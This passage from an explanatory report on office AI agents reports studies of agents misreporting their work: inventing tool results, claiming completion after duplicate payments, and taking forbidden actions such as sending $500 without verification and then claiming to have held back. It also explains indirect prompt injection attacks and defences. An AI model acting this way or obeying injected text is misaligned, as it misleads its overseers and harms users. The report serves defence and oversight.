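| Check conflicts with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
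| Tell the user about conflicts | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Asking the models to compare results with their own knowledge reduced adoption most for search and sub-agents, but it also made them reject good evidence. When the search results were correct, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. If f is the share of search results that are false, the instruction helps overall only when

7.8f > 3.3(1 − f),

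or when f is above about 30%. Even this assumes that every false answer avoided becomes a correct one. Few offices would keep using a search tool that was wrong so often. Asking for more tool calls left accuracy with correct results at 94.2%, so it is the better default.

Reliability labels had little effect. The researchers marked some false search results with a reliability score of 0.10 and told the models to consider it. The models still adopted 71.5% of these results, compared with 73.7% when the score was 0.95. If 0.10 means a 10% chance of being right, P is 8% under the formula above for a model that is right 55% of the time, so such a model should nearly always have kept its own answer. When the label was the word "Low" instead of a number, the models adopted slightly fewer, 70.3%.

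Extra training did not solve the problem either. Training on pairs of answers, one that resisted the false result and one that repeated it, reduced adoption of false results in all three models tested, but by no more than 4.7 points. Training on examples of successful answers increased adoption in one model by about 12 points.

### When a failed payment has gone through

A tool can also misreport what it did. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response an agent receives from its request's effect on the outside world. A service may complete a request but lose the reply, so the agent receives an error. It may also report success after doing only part of the work.

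Suppose an agent sends a supplier a $120 payment for toner at 10:00:00, but the request gets stuck in a queue.

| Time | What the agent receives | What the bank has done |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:30 | A timeout error | Nothing yet |
| 10:00:35 | An empty list of payments | Nothing yet |
| 10:00:40 | "Paid $120", after a second request | Paid $120 |
| 10:01:30 | Nothing | Paid another $120 from the first request |

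The agent was careful to check the list before trying again, and everything it read supported the conclusion that it had paid the supplier once. But the bank's final record, which is the ground truth, shows two payments totalling $240.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on faults like this in 25,930 simulated runs. When the original request had gone through and only the reply was missing, the strongest models checked the records, found the completed action and created duplicates in only 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. When the original request was still on its way, as in the example, the strongest models created duplicates in 56% of runs. Agents described the task as completed in 90% of all runs with a duplicate, as agents often did after faulty office work.

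Li also proves that checking cannot solve the problem in general. Suppose an agent always makes the payment within time T if the first request has failed, and completed payments take time λ to appear in the list. If the first request is only delayed, by more than T + λ, the agent sees the same thing it would have seen after a failure. It pays again, and the delayed request then causes a second payment. An agent can avoid this by waiting if it knows the longest possible delay, but few services publish that limit.

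The more reliable remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that marks requests as attempts at the same action. If two requests carry the key "toner-invoice-417", the bank makes one payment and returns the original result for the other request. When Li let every action accept a key, agents supplied one in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the second.

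Mansoor and colleagues put both precautions in the harness. After an unclear response, their program checks whether the intended change has happened, and retries with the same key only if it hasn't. In a task that required activating a customer's account and sending one welcome message, this reduced duplicates from 72% to 20% of runs at the highest fault rate. The comparison favors the program, because the researchers had told the other agent to retry without checking. In a separate trial, a version that checked but never retried created fewer duplicates than the full program (20% compared with 28%), so the check probably accounts for most of the reduction.

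Checks also have to cover the whole result. A program that checks only whether an invoice row exists, for example, would wrongly report success if the row lacked the amount.

When an agent retries a payment request and only one payment goes through, the retry may still have been unsafe, because the first request may have failed. *RetryBench* (2026) therefore replays the agent's decision in every situation that fits what the agent saw. The first request may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without appearing in the records. If the retry works in only one of these cases, the agent succeeded by luck.

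### Results that no tool returned

An agent may also state a result without having run the tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found rates of invented tool use from 0% to 42.5% among 13 models on one set of runs. The harness was partly responsible. In 462 of the 469 runs by commercial models in which no tool ran, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same response. The harness accepted the answer, which contained the result the model had predicted, and ended the task before running the tool.

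This fault is comparatively easy to fix. The harness can stop generation as soon as the model requests a tool, or reject an answer that arrives with an unexecuted request. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with the standard function-calling format.

Models also invent values after a real call returns nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models for facts such as a bank balance and made every tool call fail. A tool might return "ok" with "#Zx!!" where the balance should be. An honest agent would say it could not read the balance, but a model might answer "$4,182.30" or repeat the meaningless characters as the balance.

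The team tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, on 688 such requests. In 14.1% of its responses, the model gave an unsupported value or a false reason for not answering. It never did so when the tool returned a clear error, but the rate was 45.3% when the tool returned the status "ok" with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. Clear error messages can therefore prevent many false answers.

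Developers who cannot change the tool can reduce false responses by changing the prompt. When the researchers added one sentence requiring the model to write whether retrieval was OK or FAILED before it answered, the rate of false responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. This worked much better than the instructions Yang and colleagues tried, probably because a missing value is easier to recognise than a plausible wrong one.

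### Acting when a tool is missing

Sometimes an agent should stop or ask a question instead of acting. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, while the other version differs in a single detail, such as a missing tool or a conflicting record, that should make it refuse or ask a question. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

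Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of the pairs. Missing tools were the easiest problem. The models averaged 67% on it, and Gemini scored 96.7%. Tool failures during the task were harder, at about 56%, and conflicting evidence was hardest, at 28%.

The scores somewhat overstate how dangerous the agents were. In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have refused, it did no harm but was marked as failing because it didn't explain that it had stopped. In another 19.7%, it carried on without objecting. The remaining failures, 2.6% of the runs, were the worst, because the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back.

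In one simulated task, the tool for verifying a transfer was missing. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged this and sent $500 anyway. Several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. As with the Qwen models' arithmetic, having the evidence in the context was not enough to prevent mistakes. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the evidence that should have stopped the agent.

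These models date from May 2026 or earlier. Later ones may do better, but progress on ordinary tasks does not guarantee that. The Claude and Gemini models improved at refusing between generations, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks and worse at refusing.

### Testing whether a model weighs its evidence

A test of how well a model weighs tool results has to reward it for accepting good results as well as for rejecting bad ones. This takes two measures: the override rate, and the share of correct results that the model adopts on questions it gets wrong by itself. Both are 100% for a model that copies every result and zero for one that ignores its tools. A model with good judgment would have a low override rate and adopt a high share of the correct results.

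The tester should mix true and false results in one session and vary the false share, perhaps from 1% to 50%. The model would need access to a reliable record of the tool's past errors. It should adopt the tool's results less often as that record gets worse, with the largest drop on questions it usually gets right without the tool. The small difference between results marked 0.10 and 0.95 suggests that current models would do badly. The tester should also count the model's warnings, because a user who sees one can investigate the answer.

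Payments need a different test, because even a model with perfect judgment can pay twice if it can't yet see the first request. An office can test the payment service directly by sending the same request twice with the same key in a trial account and counting the payments.

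## When web pages and files give the model orders

Someone who wants to change what an agent does can leave text on a web page, in an email or in a file that agents are likely to read. This attack is called prompt injection, and it works when the model wrongly treats the text as an instruction and obeys it. An injected instruction can start a task the user never requested, such as sending a file to a stranger, whereas a false fact in a tool result can lead to a wrong answer.

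Willison introduced the term *prompt injection* for attacks on applications built on language models. In a *direct* injection, the user tries to override the developer's rules. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake and colleagues gave the first systematic account of attacks through retrieved text, which they called *indirect* prompt injection. They argued that models were no longer stand-alone programs with controlled inputs, so an attacker could reach users remotely by placing text where an application would retrieve it. They classified the possible harms using ideas from computer security and demonstrated attacks on their own test applications and on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

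### Why a model can confuse data with orders

The model reads the user's request and the tool results as a single text. The harness can label each part, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. But the model produces its next tool call from the whole text, including the labels, so the format doesn't prevent a sentence on a web page from affecting that call.

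Databases face a similar problem, but a program can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no such separation. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that models can reliably tell data from instructions.

A model can't simply ignore every instruction it finds in a document. An invoice may include an instruction to quote its number with the payment, and an employee who tells an agent to pay the invoice will want the agent to follow that instruction. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and attackers will try to make harmful ones look as if they do.

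Text the model writes itself can also cause trouble. Willison describes a report that OpenAI caught some models in training subverting themselves through the summaries that replace their history in long sessions. A filter that inspects only web pages and emails would miss this.

### What a connected agent puts at risk

If a model has no tools, an injected instruction can at worst produce a bad answer. But suppose the office's agent can read staff email, open suppliers' websites and send messages. Each ability is useful and not very dangerous alone, but when the agent has all three in one session, a stranger who controls a web page could use them to obtain the office's private email.

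Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim, and reach every agent that summarises one of those inboxes.

Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites where attackers had already hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams of researchers that broke agents within ten days in July. Their targets included Anthropic's browser extension and an agent's stored memory.

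An agent can also weaken protections that browsers have had for decades. Under the *same-origin policy*, a browser prevents one website from reading another's data, so a shop's page cannot read the user's bank page in the next tab. But an agent that works in both tabs can read both pages. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes University of Washington tests of seven AI browsers. In four of them, an attacker could use an injection on one page to obtain data from another site through the agent.

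### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures, and the table shows its September 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.1. The percentages are shares of all attempts, and the number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
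| Screen control | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Coding | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |

The safeguards in all four tests included *probes*, which check each tool result for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. The browser test added a second program that blocks dangerous tool calls. With both safeguards, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also had no failures in the browser, and the older Fable 5 had one in 1,100 attempts.

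No attack succeeded in the 110 browser scenarios, which is good news for users, but the true share of vulnerable scenarios of the same kind could still be as high as 2.7%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the finished safeguards. In the screen and coding tests, the attacker was an automated system trained on the test scenarios. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because real attackers rarely know the exact set-up or get 200 tries unnoticed.

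Many of the successful attacks came through Claude Opus 4.8, a more easily misled model to which Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyberattacks pass some requests. All the successful attacks by the stronger coding attacker happened after such a switch, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself. An office that uses the product is still exposed to the product's overall rate of successful attacks.

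Attacks are much more likely to succeed when repeated. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through the screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so in some scenarios every attempt must have failed.

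OpenAI's figures come from different tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives these average success rates for indirect attacks as of August: 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. These are shares of attack attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, so they do not measure the chance that a system in real use will be breached. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than Sol.

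The security company Gray Swan tested models from several developers against one set of attacks. Attackers had up to 15 attempts in 37 scenarios that covered coding, screen control and other tools. The attacks succeeded in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their injection safeguards, while the rest ran as their developers offer them to the public, so the comparison probably does not favor Claude.

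### Training and filters

The case for relying on training and filters is that attack success rates have fallen quickly and people already accept small risks from email and web browsers. VentureBeat reports that in May 2026, attacks on the browser agent with Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. By July, The Decoder reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software, and suggested that the company might have solved the problem for browsers. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), was more excited about Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection than about any of its capability scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that this newer model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test.

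Developers can also add filters without retraining the model. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft marks untrusted text so the model can recognize it, and screens inputs with a separate product called Prompt Shields. Anthropic argues that its own two layers strengthen each other because one inspects inputs and the other inspects outputs.

Two layers help most when they miss different attacks. If each misses 5% of attacks independently, 0.25% get past both, but if both miss the same well-disguised text, up to 5% could get through. In the coding results, probes cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 by about 78% for each of the two attackers. Even so, the stronger attacker succeeded more often with the probes on than the weaker one did with them off.

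New attacks can also raise a model's measured attack success rate. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test after 15 attempts. In September the rate was 4.8%, on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Other test settings also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise. But Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. *FrontierBreach*, by PromptArmor, which sells AI security, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in longer business tasks.

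Supporters of this approach want the risk to be low enough for ordinary use, and few expect to eliminate it. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Anthropic described it as far from solved when it launched an earlier version of its browser extension.

### Limits outside the model

Critics reply that a low average rate is poor protection against someone who can keep trying. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) objects that training and defensive prompts provide no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. *The Unreliable Agent* (2026), a personal blog post, argues that a prompt only influences a model, while a permission system constrains it. A model may forget or misread an instruction never to email customer records, but it cannot email them if the harness has no tool for sending email.

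CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, applies this principle inside the agent by separating the model that plans the work from the model that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains the original design. Suppose an employee writes, "Find the latest toner invoice in my inbox and send the amount to our bookkeeper."

A *privileged* model reads this request but none of the emails. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

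```python
email = find_latest_email("toner invoice")
amount = ask_reader(email, "What is the total?")
send_email(to=contacts["bookkeeper"], body=amount)
```

An ordinary program, the *interpreter*, runs the plan line by line. It fetches the email and passes it to a second, *quarantined* model, which has no tools and returns a value, such as $120. An instruction injected into the email may mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot call a tool or pass orders back to the planner, so the plan still has three steps and the message still goes to the bookkeeper.

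An attacker could also corrupt a value without changing the steps. If the employee had asked the agent to send a report to an address given in an email, an attacker could supply a false address, and the agent would send the report to the wrong person even though its plan was correct. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the tool's name, the inputs and their labels to a policy, which allows or denies the call. In this example, the policy could deny the call because the report is for staff only and the address came from an outside email.

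The policy cannot check whether a permitted value is true, so if the supplier's email states the wrong total, the bookkeeper will receive that wrong total. Someone also has to write policies that fit the office's work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance how information will move through a plan.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

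*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that mixes ordinary tool tasks with injection attacks, while its task performance stayed comparable. Comparable performance can still include a loss that matters to an office, and the loss will depend on the work.

The design suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request. It works much less well for requests such as "deal with whatever the supplier is asking for", because the steps depend on an email that the planner must not read. Operating software through the screen is harder still, because an agent normally has to look at a page before choosing where to click, and the planner must not see the page. A strict policy will also block some legitimate requests, such as sending a report to a new client whose address appears only in an email.

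If the built-in limits stop every attack, they are worth their cost when

q × a × L > d × v,

where q is the chance that a task encounters an attack, a is the attack's chance of success without the limits, L is the resulting loss, d is the share of tasks that the limits prevent, and v is the value of a completed task. Suppose one task in 10,000 encounters an attack, 1% of attacks succeed, and a success costs $50,000. The expected loss is five cents per task. If the limits prevent 5% of tasks worth $5 each, they cost 25 cents per task, so training and filters are the better choice. If a success would cost $500,000, the expected loss rises to 50 cents and the limits are worth having.

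Published success rates help estimate only one of these quantities, a. The chance of encountering an attack is harder to estimate, and it will probably grow if attackers find agents profitable to target.

### Permissions, accounts and confirmations

An office can apply simpler limits without adopting CaMeL. The most general is to give the agent only the tools and files its task requires. An agent that compares toner prices needs the supplies sheet and the web, but not the staff's email. Without access to that email, the agent has little private data to expose if it follows an injected instruction.

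Narrow permissions don't prevent misuse of the actions an agent is still allowed to take. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of an agent with permission to send email, which an attacker could trick into putting sensitive data in a plausible message. Restricting the agent to named recipients is therefore much safer than letting it email anyone. Even an agent that can only read may return a misleading summary.

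A separate account helps most in the browser. If the agent works in a profile that isn't signed in to the employee's bank or email, the kind of attack found at the University of Washington can't use those logins. The office can also give the agent a payment card with a $200 limit. But anything the office shares with the account, including the supplies workbook, remains exposed, and staff tend to share more as they ask the agent to do more.

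The office can also require confirmation before the agent sends a message or makes a payment. This stops a harmful action only if the person notices something wrong. The confirmation should show the recipient, amount and attachments, which the harness can take directly from the tool call, because a deceived model may describe the action misleadingly. Confirmation does not prevent earlier steps that didn't require it, such as changing a price in a spreadsheet, and people tend to approve requests too readily.

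When a task allows it, the office can split the work so that no session combines private data, strangers' text and the ability to send information out. An agent without access to office files could collect prices from the web. A script could then check that each price falls within a sensible range and copy only the numbers into the spreadsheet. This would keep instructions from the web pages out of the spreadsheet, though a false price might still get through.

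### A trial against attackers who know the defence

The two views differ partly on whether attacks will still rarely succeed once attackers adapt. A fair trial would compare two setups of the same model on the same office tasks, one with the best training and filters and the other with CaMeL's separation added. Independent attackers would know how each setup worked and could revise their attacks after every failure. The testers would also count how many ordinary tasks each setup completed in full.

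The training view would be right if successful attacks on the first version stayed rare as the number of attempts rose from ten to several thousand, and if the second version completed noticeably fewer tasks. If attacks succeeded more often as attackers tried harder, while the built-in limits kept working, the critics would be right, at least about agents that handle private data or money. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of scenarios are vulnerable, the testers would need to try nearly 3,000 scenarios without one successful attack.

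## How people can check what an agent did

Permissions and filters can stop a hostile web page from taking over an agent, but someone still has to check whether the agent did its ordinary work correctly. Suppose the office has 40 supplier invoices for November, totaling $4,000, and asks an agent to enter them in a new tab of the supplies workbook. The agent replies that it has finished, but agents also report success after flawed work, so the office has to check the work another way.

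People disagree about who should check an agent's work, and when. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues argue in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) that a person should take part in each decision as the agent makes it, because a finished workbook gives little sign of the choices behind it. Others would have a person review the finished result. Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues call this *co-audit* when software helps the person do it, in a 2023 Microsoft Research paper of the same name. A newer approach leaves routine checks to a program and refers only the exceptions to people. Anthropic defends this approach in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), using data from its coding agent.

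Human review is still the norm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use. In that study, 74% of the systems relied mainly on people to evaluate the work, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Many users combine methods. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result.

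### Previewing the plan

If an agent shows its plan first, the user can correct a misunderstood request before the agent changes anything. For example, if the plan for the November invoices includes "sort by date received", the bookkeeper can reply that the office sorts by the date on the invoice.

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a preview for Excel at Microsoft. Their agent asked clarifying questions, then proposed up to seven steps that the user could edit. Each of 24 spreadsheet users did one task with the preview and one without it. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but only 10 users changed the first plan. Tasks took an average of 10.4 minutes with the preview and 8.8 without it, and the finished workbooks were similar.

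The preview revealed misunderstandings earlier. With a preview, participants stated 14% of their requirements after seeing the agent's edits, compared with 41% without one. The tasks, such as making a personal budget, had no single right answer, so the study could not measure whether previews prevent errors. Microsoft has since added the feature to Copilot in Excel. Users can't catch mistakes the agent makes later, such as misreading an amount, by checking its plan.

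PISTA, an Excel agent from Sabouri and colleagues, stops whenever it changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps. The user sees the formula and the cells it reads, and can question or correct just that step. Sixteen people did one task with PISTA and another with an ordinary version of the same agent. With PISTA, they and the software found 2.12 problems per session, compared with 1.75, and completed 53% of the requirements, compared with 50%. Both differences are small for a group of sixteen.

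Participants understood the agent's work better with PISTA. Their explanations of it contained 4.38 relevant points on average, compared with 2.94 without PISTA. This is a good reason to use step-by-step approval for a workbook that someone will have to defend or maintain, but it is weaker evidence that the workbook will be correct. One participant trusted PISTA more and so felt less need to check thoroughly, which could cancel some of the benefit.

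### Approving every action

Approving an agent's actions becomes much harder when it asks hundreds of times. The long workflows in OSWorld 2.0 took an average of 318 tool calls, and a person who spent ten seconds reviewing each one would need 53 minutes.

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. The company therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

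The people refused only six commands that the automatic check allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. The experiment also concerned dangerous commands, which a program can often recognise. Entering $81 for an $18 invoice is an ordinary edit, which a check for dangerous actions is not designed to catch. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

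Anthropic's spreadsheet add-in asks for approval for a narrower set of actions. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, the add-in warns users before it overwrites existing data and asks them to confirm risky operations. *Use Claude in Excel*, the help page for the earlier beta version, lists functions that trigger a confirmation, including WEBSERVICE, which contacts a web address. These prompts can prevent data loss or leaks, but a formula that adds the wrong cells may not trigger them.

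### Records of each change

While an agent works, the software can record what it does. In the beta version, Claude highlighted every cell it changed, added explanatory comments and could list its actions in a tab named Claude Log. If the office asked only for a new tab and a highlighted cell appears on the Budget tab, the bookkeeper can see that the agent changed a cell it wasn't asked to change. Claude's answers also include *cell-level citations*, which are links to the cells used in the answer. If Claude gives a figure for November but the link leads to October's total, the bookkeeper can find the mistake by clicking the link.

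A log written by the agent is still the agent's own account. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise a screen agent at Microsoft Research. In one session, a participant read and believed a log that recorded three items added to a restaurant order, but the cart contained only two.

The spreadsheet application's own record is better evidence. Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook* describes a pane in Excel that lists who changed which cell and when, with the previous value, for the past 365 days. Users can read the entries themselves. Copilot can also summarise them, including the changes it made, according to Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel*.

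Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel* lists several gaps in the Show Changes pane. The pane leaves out changes to formatting, filters, charts and PivotTables. It may also omit the previous value when an edit is made by code or through an add-in, such as Claude for Excel. Replacing the file can clear the pane, so an agent that edits a copy with openpyxl and uploads it may leave no list of changes. Anthropic's audit logs for large customers also omit Claude for Excel, although some customers can retrieve its sessions through a separate service.

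Better displays of an agent's work don't necessarily help people judge it better. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people in each. In the first, people used the existing display, which lists and summarizes the agent's steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. For the last study, the team designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

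People found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations. When they missed an error, their confidence in the agent was 0.85 standard deviations higher than with the old display. The study had only twelve participants, so these estimates are imprecise, but greater confidence with little gain in accuracy is a bad result for a checking tool. In the second study, people who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process.

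### Checks on the saved file

Once the agent has finished, the bookkeeper can check the saved file without relying on the agent's report of what it did. An agent can read back what it wrote, but this tests only whether the entry was saved. The checks below catch different errors in the invoice task.

| Check | Catches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change one amount and recalculate | A hard-coded total | A misread invoice |
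| Count the rows and compare with 40 | A missing invoice | One invoice missing and another entered twice |
| Compare the total with $4,000 | A misread amount | Two errors that cancel out |
| Compare each row with its invoice | A wrong supplier, date or amount | An invoice with no row |
| Compare the file with an earlier copy | Damage to existing cells | Wrong entries in the new tab |

Accountants call the count of 40 and the sum of $4,000 *control totals*. The office has to get them from somewhere other than the agent's sheet, such as the suppliers' monthly statements. If the agent overlooks an invoice and also supplies the expected total, the two figures will still agree. Likewise, the correct distance between the bracket's holes had to come from the brief.

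A short script can compare the file with an earlier copy. This one checks the Supplies tab after the agent has corrected the formula in B6:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

old = load_workbook("supplies_before.xlsx")["Supplies"]
new = load_workbook("supplies.xlsx")["Supplies"]
rows = max(old.max_row, new.max_row)
cols = max(old.max_column, new.max_column)

for r in range(1, rows + 1):
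    for c in range(1, cols + 1):
        a, b = old.cell(r, c).value, new.cell(r, c).value
        if a != b:
            print(new.cell(r, c).coordinate, a, "->", b)
```

If the agent did the job properly, the script prints one line, `B6 =SUM(B2:B4) -> =SUM(B2:B5)`. If the agent typed the formula one row too high, the line begins with B5, and the bookkeeper can see that the formula replaced the price of the envelopes. The script compares formulas without calculating them, so someone still has to recalculate the workbook in Excel.

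Formulas that an agent writes can be hard to follow. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) warns that a workbook's hidden structure becomes harder to inspect when people generate formulas they don't understand, and suggests co-audit tools as a possible defence. One such tool, ColDeco, splits a complicated calculation into helper columns and groups the rows that behave alike. In an example from Gordon and colleagues, a column should combine people's initials, and ColDeco separates the rows that produced initials from those that wrongly produced a missing value. The user can then examine one row from each group instead of scrolling through hundreds.

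Undo and version history make errors easier to correct once someone has found them. Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* warns that Copilot edits the workbook directly, and suggests turning off autosave before experimenting. Users can reverse Claude's edits with Excel's ordinary undo command. It is better to catch errors early, because restoring Monday's version on Friday also removes whatever colleagues added in between.

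### Looking for what the agent left out

Suppose an agent has to find the November invoices in an office's email and enter them in a spreadsheet. It enters 36, and the bookkeeper compares every row with its invoice and finds no mistakes. This check shows that the 36 entries are right, but not whether the agent missed any invoices.

To find omissions, the bookkeeper has to start from another source. Suppose the bookkeeper picks 20 payments for November invoices from the bank records and finds 18 of them in the agent's sheet. The agent therefore seems to have found about 90% of the invoices. If A is the number the agent found, B the number in the independent search and M the number in both, an estimate of the true total is

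N ≈ A × B / M = 36 × 20 / 18 = 40.

About four of an estimated 40 invoices are missing, and the search has identified two of them. The bookkeeper can look for the others by matching the remaining payments. The estimate assumes that the agent was equally likely to find invoices inside and outside the bank sample. If the agent tended to overlook unpaid invoices, which don't appear in the bank records either, the true total would be higher.

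An agent's log is a poor source for finding what the agent missed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to have an agent find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and five of ten attempts ended with a wrong list. In most of those, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section, although the section's heading was on the screen, so a log of what the agent read would not include those recipes.

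### When a second model agrees

Asking another model to check the work is inexpensive, but it gives less protection if both models make the same mistakes. If each model misreads 10% of the amounts and the second repeats half of the first one's errors, both will be wrong on at least 5% of the amounts, often with the same wrong number.

Studies have found that language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shared errors are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that when models judge other models' answers, judges from different developers share errors about as much as judges from the same developer. The earlier paper's main analysis used multiple-choice answers, which may explain the difference. Neither result supports treating a model from another developer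 as an independent check.

Another kind of automatic judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built for making decisions. Comparing answers can also fail completely. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction to find.

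Gordon and colleagues advise against relying on a model alone to audit its own work. They give the example of a lawyer who used ChatGPT to write a legal motion that cited invented cases. The lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got a yes. The judge later fined the lawyer.

A second model is more useful for checking an agent's work when it has a precise question and evidence that does not come from the agent. Yen and colleagues planted errors in correct financial workbooks and gave their judging model the originals for comparison. It caught all five sets of hard-coded values and all six wrong ranges, but missed both errors in absolute references, which use a $ sign to keep a cell reference fixed when someone copies a formula. An office seldom has a correct workbook to compare with, but it can give the second model the original invoices and withhold the agent's summary.

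### How many errors people find

People also miss many errors when they check spreadsheets. Panko reports that in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people found an average of 60% of the errors. In one study of experienced developers, half of the 14 planted errors were each caught by fewer than 40% of the participants. Fewer than 60% caught even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14. In another experiment, experienced users finished sooner than novices but found no more errors.

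According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), the inspectors in such experiments looked at every formula, so an employee who skims a workbook will probably find fewer errors. Adding inspectors helps, but people, like models, often overlook the same errors. In software, one inspector finds 40% to 60% of the errors and a group finds 70% to 80%, which is less than the 87.5% that three people would find together if each independently found half.

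People may also feel sure of work that is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes defective but still passed the automatic tests, and sometimes defective in a way that made them fail. People readily found the defect when a test failed, but when the tests passed, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Many ran general checks that could not have exposed it.

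Dhanorkar found developers treating test results as a guarantee that code was correct, but code with a silent defect can still pass its tests. Checking only that a spreadsheet opens without error messages has the same weakness. A useful check must give a different result if the suspected error is present, as when someone changes an input to see whether the total changes.

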